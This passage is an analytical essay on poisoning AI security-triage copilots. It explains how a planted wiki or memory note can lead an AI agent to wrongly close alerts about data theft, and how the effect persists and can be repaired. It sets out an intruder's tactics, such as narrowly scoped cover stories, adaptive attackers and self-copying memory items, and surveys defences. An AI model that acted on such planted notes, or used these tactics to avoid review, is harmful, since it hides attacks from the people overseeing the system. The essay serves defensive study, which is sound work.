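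An intruder could plant several notes, or a single broad one that dismisses everything from FS-07. Each extra note is another edit that someone might notice. A broad note is less believable, because few innocent explanations cover a strange login, a new program and a large transfer at once. It is also easier to spot, because many different alerts about one server close for the same reason. The narrow note leads to one routine closure a night, just like BK-02's.

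This limits how far a wider scope can raise the number of closures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each wrongful closure has a 5 percent chance of leading someone to find and remove the note. If the copilot follows the note every time, a note that matches ten alerts causes about 8 wrongful closures on average, and one that matches 1,000 causes about 20. If the chance of discovery is only 0.5 percent per closure, the narrow note causes 9.8 and the broad one about 199. An intruder therefore gains much more from a wider scope when almost nobody checks closed alerts.

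## How fast a false note acts and how fast it can be undone

The harm from a planted note also depends on how long three periods last. The first runs from the alert to the verdict, the second from the wrongful closure until someone realizes the note is false, and the third from then until the team has removed the note and reopened the alerts closed because of it. The usual argument that copilots are dangerous because they are fast concerns only the first period. For FS-07, the first period might last seconds, the second weeks, and the third a day.

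### From alert to verdict

In Canale's simulation, flash-lite took about 0.9 seconds per alert and Gemini 4 about 6.1. A small model on local hardware took a third of a second.

Human analysts take minutes to handle a ticket. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed this work in a university SOC for their February 2026 workshop paper, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. Two of the researchers had worked there as entry-level analysts and had built an assistant that collects logs and drafts a report for the analyst to check. They handled eight real tickets twice, averaging 13.1 minutes by hand and 8.5 with the assistant.

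The researchers alternated whether tickets were handled first by hand or with the assistant, because whoever handled a ticket a second time already knew it. On first attempts alone, four tickets took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand, and the other four took 10.0 with the assistant. The evidence is thin, since there were only eight tickets and the people timing the tool had built it. But it suggests that an assistant saves an analyst minutes per ticket, whereas a triage agent working alone needs only seconds in total.

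Those seconds often make no difference. Suppose the FS-07 alert fires at 2:10, the first analyst arrives at 8:00, and the note would persuade either reader. The agent closes the alert at 2:10, while the analyst closes it soon after 8:00. The intruder finishes copying at 4:00 in both cases, because until then the alert is either closed or unread.

The difference becomes large if automatic closure means that no person ever opens the alert, because an analyst who might have doubted the note at 8:00 never sees it. This harm comes from the agent's authority to close alerts, so an agent that took an hour would do just as much. Speed adds a smaller danger by removing the time an alert would spend in the queue, when a colleague may find out that the note is false or a second alert about FS-07 may make the first look worse. A SOC could regain some of that time by waiting a few hours before the agent's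 "benign" verdicts take effect.

Speed also helps when the agent recognizes an attack. Canale used a model's verdicts on 73 simulated attacks to simulate the response under two policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert after a delay typical of working hours. Under the second, a "malicious" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 immediately isolated the affected account or machine, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and everything else went to a person.

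| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automation was about three times as fast at containing attacks, but it contained only about half as many. The median containment time doesn't reflect this because it excludes attacks that were never contained. The automatic policy also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the mistaken actions only to 1.3 a day.

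The human delays in this comparison are assumptions, and the simulation included no planted notes. A planted note that changed the model's decision would make the trade-off worse, because some incidents would be closed quickly instead of contained quickly.

A new note can also reach a copilot quickly. In the test system in *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026), new records entered the search index after 0.9 seconds on average, because the software checked for changes every two seconds. An analyst may not come across a new wiki page for months. But an intruder who can plant the note a week before the theft gains little from fast indexing.

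### From wrongful closure to discovery

A copilot can retrieve a wiki page for years if the page has no expiry date and nobody edits it. But items in a copilot's memory may lose influence as the memory fills up, and two studies from 2026 followed false or malicious items across separate sessions.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on sequences of up to 60 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a new session. Each agent used one of five memory systems. The attacker's text appeared once, usually in the first task. In sequences with one kind of task, a basic version of the text came back in 33 to 90 percent of later sessions, depending on the memory system, and the agents acted on it in 8 to 21 percent.

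In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of tasks, the effect faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the agents still acted on the text in about 15 percent of sessions more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta always keeps a core part of its memory in the model's input. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, all five systems retrieved the text less often. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56 to 8 percent, and its agents never acted on the text in later sessions.

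A false lesson about FS-07 would probably fade more slowly, because it would compete with few other lessons about that server and the copilot would retrieve it every night in response to nearly the same alert. If it were stored in a general file that the copilot reads for every investigation, it would resemble an item in Letta's core memory. However, the text in *MemoryDojo* contained instructions, whereas the planted note is a cover story. The study also counts sessions instead of days, so it can't be used to estimate how many weeks a lesson would last.

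*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content was still in memory after the first session in 84 percent of cases, and it led to a harmful result in a later session in 50 percent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stores a payment procedure that is valid only until June 30, leaves out the end date, and follows the procedure in July. An honest note about a temporary data migration could become false in the same way, and an intruder could then exploit it without writing anything.

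A false item can also produce copies of itself. In *MemoryDojo*, agents that acted on the attacker's text sometimes recorded what they had done, and the record repeated the text. Between 18 and 40 percent of the later sessions in which the basic text came back included at least one such copy.

Something similar could happen with Elastic's internal copilot, which draws on the past 30 days of closed cases. If an analyst accepts "nightly backup" as the explanation for FS-07 every night, each closure becomes evidence for the next. The 30-day limit then gives no protection, because there is always a recent case. A person who looks up the alert's history will also find a list of closures that gets longer and more reassuring each night.

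### What remains after deletion

*ConfusedPilot* (2024), a paper from the University of Texas at Austin, raised the problem of deleted documents early on. The researchers tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. When they added a false sales report alongside the true one, Copilot described and linked to both. It ignored the true report only when the false one also contained instructions to the model. FS-07 may have no true document to contradict the planted note, so the first result is less reassuring than it sounds.

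The researchers then deleted the false report and kept asking the same question. Copilot continued to use the report for about 42 seconds, or 74 seconds when they removed the false text but kept the document. It used true documents for up to about three minutes after deletion. These delays occurred because Copilot updated its index only at intervals. Mandy (2024) warns in a summary also titled *ConfusedPilot* that corrupted information may persist "for a period of time", which could suggest a much longer delay. A delay of about a minute hardly matters for an alert that fires once a night.

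The original paper also described a more lasting route, in which an employee writes a new document based on Copilot's false answer, and that document remains after someone deletes the planted one. Since 2024, memory systems have automated this step by having agents write their own summaries and lessons, so a single false statement can lead to many others that no employee knows about.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with made-up secrets. The researchers gave an agent a secret, let the software build a summary, and deleted the original record. One direct question then recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, compared with none for agents that had never received it. The summaries copied the records word for word, so this result mostly shows that a model can read a leftover copy. In another test, only separate parts of each secret and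 a rule for combining them survived, and the models still reconstructed 62 to 99 percent of the secrets.

Deleting or rebuilding every summary made from the original record reduced recovery to zero, but the researchers had a complete list of those summaries, which a SOC may not have. *MemCut* (2026) found that deleting the original statement of a fact made an assistant 12 to 50 percentage points less likely to answer questions about it correctly, yet 85 to 99 percent of the facts could still be recovered from less direct forms in the remaining memory.

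These two studies concern privacy. In triage, a leftover copy is harmful only if the copilot retrieves it and acts on it. But the planted note is worse than a secret in one respect, because the next alert from FS-07 triggers the search without anyone having to ask about the note.

### From discovery to repair

Once the team knows that the note is false, a copilot has a clear advantage over a human analyst, because one deletion can protect every later alert. According to Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents*, an agent stops considering a lesson once someone rejects it. The fix takes minutes if the lesson has no copies elsewhere.

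Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is less reliable. Chen and colleagues asked agents to do this without identifying the malicious item. When the item had entered memory, the agents removed or neutralized it in 86 percent of cases, but they did so while keeping all the good memories they were supposed to preserve in only 56 percent. In a SOC, such a clean-up might remove the lesson about BK-02 along with the one about FS-07, and the copilot would then start escalating the real backup every night. A person who deletes a specific entry avoids most of this risk.

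Deleting the note changes only later verdicts, so the team also has to find the alerts the copilot already closed and judge them again without the note. At Canale's 6.1 seconds per alert, re-running ten alerts takes about a minute and 1,000 takes less than two hours. At 13.1 minutes each, analysts would need more than two hours for ten alerts and about 218 hours for 1,000.

Re-running the copilot without the note can still miss attacks, because copilots wrongly close some attack alerts even when there is no note. With only ten alerts about FS-07, a person should therefore read them all. Re-running is more useful when there are hundreds of alerts, to decide which ones people should read first. People should still check at least a sample of the alerts that remain closed.

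The team can do this only if it began keeping the right records before the attack:

- the notes that the model received for each verdict, in the version that existed at the time
- the alert and log data behind the verdict, so that a re-run has something to work on
- the model and the prompt that produced it
- the author, date and source of each note, and any lessons or summaries made from it

Some products keep part of this record. Microsoft's triage agent records each verdict with its reasoning and evidence. An analyst could search those records for "backup", but would miss any closure whose explanation didn't mention the note. Microsoft also records Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory updates in audit logs that SOC analysts can search. Its stated goal is to trace information from the source, through what Copilot remembered, to its influence on later interactions. If a SOC has no record of which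 notes the model received, it can instead review every closed alert about FS-07, which works well for a narrow note but badly for a broad one.

Privacy and investigation call for different kinds of deletion. *Lightfoot* (2026) presents a retrieval system that, by default, also removes the lines in its query log that cite a deleted document. This helps erase personal data, but in a SOC those lines could show which alerts the planted note affected. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) criticizes a version of the memory software mem0 for copying the text of deleted memories into a history table. An investigator could use that text, as long as the copilot couldn't retrieve it. A SOC should therefore disable a planted note and save the evidence before erasing anything.

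### Correcting what a staff believes

A SOC can't look up which analysts have heard that FS-07 runs a backup. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts in the university SOC relied on undocumented knowledge and shared it informally, so correcting the wiki page would not reach everyone who knew what it said. The manager would have to post a message and repeat it at each shift handover, and someone who had been on vacation might still close the alert a week later.

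It is also harder to tell which of the analysts' past closures the note influenced. An analyst may have written only "benign" on the ticket and may not remember whether the note affected the decision. The team can list every FS-07 ticket, but people then have to reinvestigate each one or give the work to a copilot.

However, an analyst can learn more from a correction than a copilot does. An analyst who learns that an intruder wrote the FS-07 note will probably wonder what else the same account edited. Rejecting one lesson doesn't make a copilot scrutinize the next one more closely. No study appears to have measured how long either kind of correction takes in a working SOC.

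A team with an advisory copilot may have to correct both the copilot and the analysts. If analysts have read "nightly backup" in the copilot's summaries for two weeks, some will still believe it after an administrator deletes the lesson. When the copilot escalates the next FS-07 alert, one of them might tell it that the activity is the nightly backup, which would restore the false lesson.

### What each extra day adds

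In the formula for expected wrongful closures, time enters mainly through N, the number of attack alerts that arrive before someone removes the note. If the alerts come at a steady rate, then roughly

N = r × (D + R)

where r is the number of alerts per day, D is the number of days from the first alert to discovery, and R is the number of days from discovery until the note is out of use. The time from alert to verdict doesn't appear, because a faster verdict doesn't make the intruder set off more alerts.

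FS-07 sets off one alert a night, so each extra night adds one to N. With the invented values from the first worked example, each night adds about 0.13 expected wrongful closures for either reader, or about 1.3 after ten nights, 4 after 30 and 12 after 90. If the note lasted 30 nights with the copilot but ten with the analysts, it would be three times as dangerous with the copilot, even though the two readers were equally vulnerable each night.

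However, the number of closures is an imperfect measure of harm. If an intruder can copy every customer record in three nights, finding the note on the tenth night instead of the thirtieth doesn't protect those records. W, the expected number of closures that stand, also understates the harm when repair comes late. If the team re-runs every closed alert after a month and reopens them all, W falls to zero, but the intruder still has the records. A SOC should therefore track how long the intruder went unnoticed as well as how many closures the team reversed.

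The copilot's faster repair helps most when discovery is also fast. Suppose removing the note takes two days with a human staff and almost no time with a copilot. The copilot then reduces N from three to one if discovery takes one day, but only from 32 to 30 if discovery takes 30 days.

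## What catches an alert closed in error

In many SOCs, both a copilot and an analyst read the FS-07 note. The copilot proposes a verdict and the analyst accepts or rejects it, so the analyst is the first check on a wrongful closure. A reviewer of closed alerts may provide a second, and the SOC can also set fixed limits on which alerts a copilot may close.

### From an anonymous edit to a fluent explanation

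Suppose the note about FS-07 is an unsigned edit to a wiki page. An analyst who opens the page can see that nobody put a name to it and that it is nine days old. The copilot may receive only the sentence itself, and might then write this for the analyst:

> This is likely benign. The transfer started at 02:10, within the nightly backup window for FS-07, and there are no failed logins or malware detections on this host. I recommend closing the alert.

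An analyst who checks the start time and the lack of other detections in the logs will find that the copilot got both right. That makes the whole explanation look reliable, including the backup window, which is false. The backup also reads like a fact about the server in the copilot's explanation, although it came from a claim by an unknown person on the wiki.

The protection an analyst adds depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. With the invented values from the first worked example, the note makes an analyst working alone wrongly close an extra 15 percent of attack alerts (0.3 × 0.5), and a triage agent an extra 19 percent (0.95 × 0.2). If the copilot only proposes those closures and the analyst accepts a share *a* of them, the pair wrongly closes an extra 0.19 × *a*. The note is therefore more dangerous to the pair than to the analyst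 alone if the analyst accepts more than about 79 percent of these proposals. This calculation leaves out cases where the analyst also finds the note independently, which would make the pair wrongly close more alerts.

### How closely analysts check a verdict

Security staff say they are wary of language models. In the Reddit posts that Nath and colleagues analyzed, 55 of 58 opinions on the models' reliability were negative, as were 41 of 47 on their autonomy. Several posters had caught a model inventing facts, and one advised treating it like an intern who may gather information but not touch anything critical. Nearly all the posts came from one forum, and people who post about a tool may not be typical of its users.

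People may also check less than they say they do. One senior analyst in the study described the team's approach as "trust but verify" and didn't let the model take actions. But the same analyst reported that the average time to triage an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two, which leaves very little time to look up a backup schedule.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* records what analysts did with a copilot's verdicts in a working SOC. The analysts and the copilot agreed on 72 tickets and disagreed outright on the seven described earlier. In the one clear error, a computer had contacted a legitimate website that shows visitors their internet address. The alert's reference text mentioned malware that uses the same site, and the copilot wrote as though that malware were on the computer. The analyst noticed the mistake and closed the ticket.

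This is good evidence that the analysts were reading what the companion wrote. But in all seven disagreements the companion had proposed "malicious", so the analysts were correcting or softening an alarm. The study has no case of an analyst rejecting a "benign" verdict, which is what an analyst would have to do to catch the FS-07 alert. Perhaps none of the companion's benign verdicts was wrong, or perhaps nobody noticed the errors.

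*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) has a similar gap. It tested the Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by staff. Analysts who had the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77 percent more accurate. They also spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails and didn't simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. Bono, who works at Microsoft, attributes part of the gain to how the agent orders the queue. An email wrongly classified as benign would presumably be far down that queue, where analysts look least.

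### Experiments with wrong advice

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared eleven master's students who worked unaided on security tasks with ten who could use a language model. The model helped most with the easier tasks. For one legitimate email, 88 percent of the aided group said it wasn't phishing, compared with 18 percent of the unaided group.

On the hardest tasks, the results were mixed. Several students who used a model chose the wrong defense strategy in one question, and the aided group tended to match one strategy to the wrong threats. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the model's fluent answers led students to accept bad advice. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the students' answers rather than testing it by giving students advice known to be wrong. The groups were also small and differed in average age, so the study is more useful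 for deciding what to test than for estimating how common the problem is.

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants triaged a series of alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that sometimes gave deliberately misleading advice. Not all of them were professional analysts. Some checked less and less as the session went on and came to describe their decisions as obvious. Others lost trust after an early mistake and kept checking and overruling the tool even when it was right. Participants were also more likely to accept advice in assertive language than advice with hedges.

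If this holds in real SOCs, analysts whose copilot has been right about BK-02 for months will have learned to accept the word "backup" before the first alert about FS-07 arrives. However, Malamas and Koutras don't report the number of participants or the size of the effects. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some people could have encountered an early mistake.

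*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a plan for a more informative trial, with 40 participants, 15 of them practitioners, to test whether better confidence displays improve triage. There appears to be no published measurement yet of how often working analysts accept a copilot's wrong "benign" verdict.

### The cost of checking everything

Analysts could avoid automation bias by redoing every investigation, but then the copilot would save them no time. ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), a survey by a professional association, suggests that checking already takes a lot of time. Of 856 security professionals who use AI at work, 63 percent said they spent more time reviewing its output than a year earlier, and 65 percent said they spent more time deciding when to trust it.

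Among people whose stress had risen because of AI, 74 percent reported extra reviewing, compared with 57 percent of those whose stress had fallen. The survey can't show which caused which, and it covers many security jobs besides triage. In the Reddit study, one poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting a model as dealing with incidents.

In the same survey, 62 percent of respondents were also highly concerned about over-reliance on AI, and 24 percent said their employers often expected them to act on AI output they didn't fully understand. Half said their organization holds the human responsible when an AI recommendation turns out badly. An analyst in that position may be blamed for closing the FS-07 alert without having had the time or information to question the note.

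More checking doesn't help if the analyst checks the wrong things. An analyst could spend 20 minutes confirming every timestamp and file size in the copilot's explanation and still miss the false note, which a one-minute look at the job schedule would expose.

### Why closures get less review

An escalated alert automatically goes to a second person, who soon finds out if the escalation was a mistake. A closed alert leaves the queue, and nobody is waiting for it. A busy team has little reason to reread it, because doing so usually confirms that it was harmless.

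Many organizations seem to guard more carefully against wrong actions by AI than against wrong closures. According to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, 86 percent of organizations don't let AI take even small remediation actions (steps to contain or repair an attack) without human oversight. The figure doesn't cover closing alerts, which some of these organizations may let AI do without oversight. Closing an alert may not seem like an action because it changes nothing on the network. But wrong closures are harder to notice. If a copilot wrongly disconnects a laptop, the owner will call within minutes, whereas nobody except the intruder will know if it wrongly closes the FS-07 alert.

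### What a 5 percent sample would catch

The usual remedy is to review a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose the note has caused ten wrongful closures and a reviewer looks at 5 percent of all closures. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that it includes at least one. If the intruder needs only three nights, and so causes three closures, that chance drops to about 14 percent.

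The reviewer must also recognize the mistake. If the reviewer recognizes each sampled wrongful closure with probability *r*, the chance of catching at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × r)¹⁰

| r, chance of recognizing a wrongful closure | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 5% |

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate incidents, cites operational data suggesting that more senior analysts typically detect 85 to 90 percent of real attacks under time pressure. At that rate, the sample would catch the theft about 35 to 37 percent of the time. That estimate is probably too high for FS-07, because the reviewer would see the same quiet logs, the same note and the copilot's explanation. In the European SOC exercise described earlier, analysts often reached the right verdict without identifying the true cause.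 A reviewer who asks only whether the verdict seems right may therefore have an *r* close to 0.1. It should help to hide the copilot's explanation until the reviewer has reached a verdict, and to require the reviewer to confirm the reason for the closure as well as the verdict.

In the first worked example, the copilot's *c*, the chance that a later check reopens a wrongly closed alert, was 0.3. A 5 percent sample could achieve that if the reviewer recognized 70 percent of the wrongful closures in it and the team reopened all ten after finding one, but both conditions are hard to meet.

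Larger samples quickly take a lot of work. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, the reviewer would have to look at about 26 percent of all closures. If a copilot closes 2,000 alerts a day, even a 5 percent sample would mean 100 reviews, or about 22 hours of work at the 13.1 minutes per ticket that analysts in the university SOC averaged by hand.

A SOC could get much more from the same effort by sampling notes instead of alerts. If the team adds or edits 20 notes a week and someone reviews the first closure that relies on each one, that takes only 20 reviews a week, and the closure of the first FS-07 alert is certain to be among them. The reviewer can also check the job schedule once and apply the answer to every later alert. This requires a record of which notes the copilot received for each verdict. An edited note must also count as new, since an intruder could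 otherwise add FS-07 to the old note about BK-02.

### Limits on what a copilot may close

Review happens after the mistake, but a fixed limit can prevent some wrongful closures by sending certain alerts to a person whatever the model concludes. Canale built a complete pipeline around this idea. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of the container meant to isolate it, go directly to analysts, as does any alert that the detection software scores at 0.9 or more on a risk scale from 0 to 1. The model judges the rest, and its "benign" verdict closes an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

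Canale ran the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. Of the 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the other 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdict. It lost none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In the simpler pipeline without these limits, the same model lost nearly a third of the detected attacks.

Losing none of only 25 attacks is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11 percent. After fixing the design, Canale generated three new periods, in which the model lost four attacks. The fixed limits greatly reduce what the model can get wrong, but they don't make its remaining decisions safe.

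Part of the improvement came from better detection software, which gave the model cleaner alerts and often raised several for one attack. To isolate the effect of the confidence and risk limits, Canale replayed the same model answers without them. This lost four more attacks and produced 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. For most SOCs, sending one or two more attacks to an analyst seems worth a few extra false alarms.

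The limits also worked fairly well against the adaptive attacker, which hid none of the seven attacks it targeted in the complete pipeline. In the simpler pipeline, where most attacks had no other route to an analyst, adding the confidence and risk limits reduced the attacker's success rate against flash-lite from 56 to 30 percent after eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, the rate fell from 17 to 8 percent after four attempts.

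A planted note would probably weaken the confidence limit, because a model given an apparently official explanation is likely to state higher confidence. Stated confidence can also be meaningless. Canale fine-tuned some small models that gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the limit never stopped them, and one missed 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk score is a better basis for a limit because it comes from detection software that doesn't read the notes.

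It is less certain that the risk score would be high enough for FS-07. The detection software in the complete pipeline found 88 percent of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17 percent of attacks of other types. It was also weak at detecting some kinds of data theft that leave traces in only one log, until Canale added a measure of normal volume for each hour of the day. Measures that ignored the time of day raised alarms about nightly backups and missed most of the unusual copying between sites.

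A SOC could instead set a limit for the case it fears most. For example, it might let the copilot close a large-transfer alert only if the job scheduler lists a matching backup, which software can check without using the model. The copilot would still close BK-02's alerts every night, but FS-07's would go to a person however convincing the note was. An intruder could defeat the limit by also adding a false job to the scheduler, but that requires access to a second system.

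A general requirement for evidence is useful, but the wrong evidence can satisfy it more easily than a specific one. In the more accurate design by Tsegai and colleagues, the agent always retrieved at least one record before making a final decision on an attack alert. It averaged 2.78 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.93 before escalating one, and it escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five common designs had missed. For FS-07, however, the retrieved records would fit the note, so the requirement has to specify the record that could prove the note wrong.

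### Provenance checks on notes

A SOC can also check a note's provenance (where it came from and who has changed it) to try to stop a false note before the copilot relies on it. In *RAG-H*, Ceraku proposes a system that does this for threat intelligence, the reports security teams collect about attackers and their methods.

RAG-H gives each document a trust score when it enters the collection, based on its digital signature, its format and the reputation of its source. It rejects documents with low scores and labels doubtful ones. When someone asks a question, the system finds relevant documents and favors those that other documents support. It also removes lines that look like instructions to the model. If the overall trust score is too low or the documents contradict each other, the system takes no automatic action and sends the case to an analyst.

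Ceraku tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 300 documents, 90 of which were poisoned. Of the five documents the system retrieved for each question, a median of about three were poisoned without the defenses and about two with them. The defended system also gave fewer correct answers, even when the collection contained no poisoned documents, largely because it often declined to answer, which counted as wrong. Sending doubtful cases to a person may be the right choice in a SOC, but it adds to the analysts' workload. Ceraku simulated the analysts' feedback and didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defenses.

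Triage notes would be harder for such a system to assess than threat reports. Several organizations may report on the same attacker, but a genuine note about a local oddity often has no other document to support it. The note about the "drop table" furniture would look as isolated as the planted one. The source's reputation wouldn't distinguish the notes about BK-02 and FS-07 either, because both are on the company's own wiki. And if analysts keep accepting the backup explanation, a system that learns from their feedback may rate the false note as more reliable.

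Simpler provenance rules might suit notes better. A SOC could let a copilot use a note to close alerts only if the note has a named owner, an expiry date and approval from a second person who has checked the claim. Notes without these could still appear in the copilot's explanation, labeled as unverified and with the date of the last edit. The analyst would then at least see the anonymous edit again. No study appears to have measured how much such a label changes analysts' decisions about triage notes.

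### Which checks also protect human readers

Most of these checks would work for analysts too. A reviewer can sample closures regardless of who made them, and an approval step protects everyone who reads the wiki. A SOC can also require two people to close any alert with a high risk score, though a small team may not have the staff time. Only the limit on stated confidence has no useful human equivalent, since experience and confidence predicted analysts' performance poorly in the European exercise.

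Reviewing the first alert closed because of each new note is harder when the readers are human, because an analyst may not record which note they used, or may not know that a colleague's remark came from one. The ticketing system could require a reason and a link to the evidence to close an alert. Some analysts would probably just paste in the wiki page, so the form should require the job schedule when the reason is a backup.

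Checking the notes also comes too late if a false claim has already spread by word of mouth. Requiring a look at the job schedule before closing an alert would stop an analyst who read the false note, a colleague who only heard about it, or the copilot from closing the alert in error.

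## Whether the risk is new or an old one amplified

A look at the job schedule exposes the false note about FS-07 whether a person or a copilot is reading it, which suggests that copilots may not have changed the problem much. The argument that the risk is old runs as follows:

1. Analysts already close alerts because of notes they haven't checked.
2. Suppression rules already close alerts automatically, at once and without any doubt.
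3. So a copilot that closes alerts because of a planted note adds nothing different in kind.

Analysts do close alerts for reasons they haven't checked, as the European SOC exercise showed. It is less clear how often those reasons come from written notes, since the interns in the Dutch field study seem to have rarely used a wiki. The evidence that analysts rely on unchecked reasons is therefore stronger for habit and hearsay than for notes.

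### Suppression rules and exclusions

A suppression rule might close or hide any alert about a large transfer from BK-02 that starts between 01:00 and 04:00. The software doesn't check whether a backup is running that night or where the data is going, unless someone has added a condition for that.

An antivirus exclusion makes antivirus software skip certain files, so there is no alert to close. Companies use exclusions to keep scans from slowing down or breaking software they trust. Huntress' *You Can Run, but You Can’t Hide* lists four kinds in Microsoft Defender, for programs, folders, file extensions and internet addresses. Creating one requires administrator privileges.

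A fixed exception can still cover more than its writer intended. According to Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location*, excluding a folder also excludes nearly everything in its subfolders, and excluding a file extension without naming a folder excludes every file with that extension.

Intruders can abuse exclusions by adding their own, as QakBot did, or by using ones that already exist. MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* has an entry for the second method, in which intruders put their files where the defenders' software is set not to scan. They don't have to change any settings, so defenders have no suspicious change to find.

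### The Kaseya attack of July 2021

Criminals benefited from a legitimate exclusion on July 2, 2021, when they spread the REvil ransomware through Kaseya VSA, a program IT service companies use to manage their customers' computers. LevelBlue's *Diving Deeper Into the Kaseya VSA Attack* reports that the attack affected roughly 60 service companies and 1,500 of their customers.

The attackers exploited a flaw in VSA servers that Kaseya hadn't yet patched, and sent a malicious update to the computers those servers managed. According to Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021), Kaseya required customers to exclude VSA's folders from malware scanning. The program that installed the ransomware arrived in one of those folders, so antivirus software that followed the exclusion ignored it. Fortinet (2021) adds that Kaseya recommended the same exception for customers' security alerts to prevent false positives,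 which is much the same reason SOCs write triage notes.

The exclusion was only part of the cause. The update also tried to switch off many of Microsoft Defender's protections, and the ransomware ran inside an old but genuine Microsoft program. Sophos reports that several security products detected the ransomware despite the exclusion. It also says that one of its own features, which blocks mass file encryption, ignores folder exclusions. Sophos is describing its own product, but the design is sensible because one exception can't switch off every check.

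Kaseya's exclusion was legitimate and the attackers didn't write it, so the attack is more like a theft through BK-02, where a true note gives cover, than like the false note about FS-07. It is good evidence that automatic exceptions could help attackers on a large scale before SOCs had copilots, but nobody planted a false exception.

### What a triage agent combines

A triage agent may add risk even if analysts already trust unchecked notes and suppression rules already close alerts automatically. A wiki note is easy to write, but it takes effect only if an analyst reads and believes it. A suppression rule takes effect immediately, but usually only a few people can create one. A triage agent may close alerts based on a sentence that any wiki editor can write, with no person involved.

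This combination has some precedent. If a SOC had let a script read its list of expected backup servers from a shared spreadsheet, anyone who could edit the spreadsheet could have added FS-07. But the script would have needed the exact server name in the right column, while an agent can apply a loosely worded paragraph even if nobody wrote it for a machine.

A triage agent can also be safer than a suppression rule, because a false rule would hide the alert every time, while an agent can reject the exception. Gemini 4 usually rejected the cover stories in Canale's simulation, and an agent with access to the job schedule could find that FS-07 has no backup job.

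### Persistence and a lack of skepticism

People who argue that AI agents have a new weakness often start with persistence. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, who points out that an attacker can plant a false fact once and an assistant may act on it weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

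Kasabji compares this with prompt injection, where an attacker's instructions usually stop working when the conversation ends. The persistence is less new when compared with the risk to human readers, because a false line on a wiki page can also mislead an analyst weeks after the intruder wrote it.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, argues that agents lack human intuition, skepticism and situational awareness. Its example is about agents that browse the web and follow malicious instructions, not agents that triage alerts. The claim is too general for triage notes, because how much a copilot doubts a false statement depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the evidence it can access. Analysts know things about their workplace that a copilot doesn't, but they don't always use that knowledge.

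In CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), Chris Cochran, who leads AI security at SANS Institute, prefers the broader term "context poisoning" because false information can enter anywhere a model takes in data, including its memory and its conversations with other agents. Cochran also stresses that an agent may act on what it reads. This ability to act matters more here than persistence, since a copilot can close the FS-07 alert and a misleading wiki page can't do that by itself.

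### Scope and write access

A triage note is prose, so the copilot has to infer which alerts it covers. Suppose the planted note says, "Nightly transfers from the file servers are backups." The copilot must decide whether FS-07 is one of those servers, whether 4:30 is still night, and whether it matters that the data is going somewhere new. If it reads the note broadly, it could close alerts that an honest writer of the same note would not have meant to cover.

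Analysts also have to interpret triage notes, so the copilot's need to interpret them is new only in comparison with suppression rules. A team can run a proposed rule on last month's alerts and get an exact list of those it would have hidden. To test a note, the team has to run the copilot on those alerts with and without it, and the result may change with the next model. This is less exact than testing a rule, but more practical than asking every analyst to judge a month of alerts twice.

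More people can usually edit a wiki than can write a suppression rule. This point came up in a March 2026 Hacker News thread about an article by a user called aminerj, who had added three false documents to a collection of five. A model then gave a false financial figure even though the true one was also in its input. Aminerj argued that such an attack needs no special access in most organizations, since the right to edit a wiki page or submit a support ticket that the system later reads may be enough.

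One user, skrebbel, objected that this shows only that people with access to things have access to them, just as anyone who can edit a company's website can publish lies on it. Another user, diffeomorphism, thought the system had worked as intended, given that three of the eight documents supported the false answer.

Skrebbel is right that the ability to edit a page isn't a flaw in the model. But companies often decide who can edit a wiki at a time when the worst likely result of a bad edit is a confused colleague. If a triage agent later starts closing alerts based on that wiki, the same unchanged permission also lets editors influence which alerts get closed.

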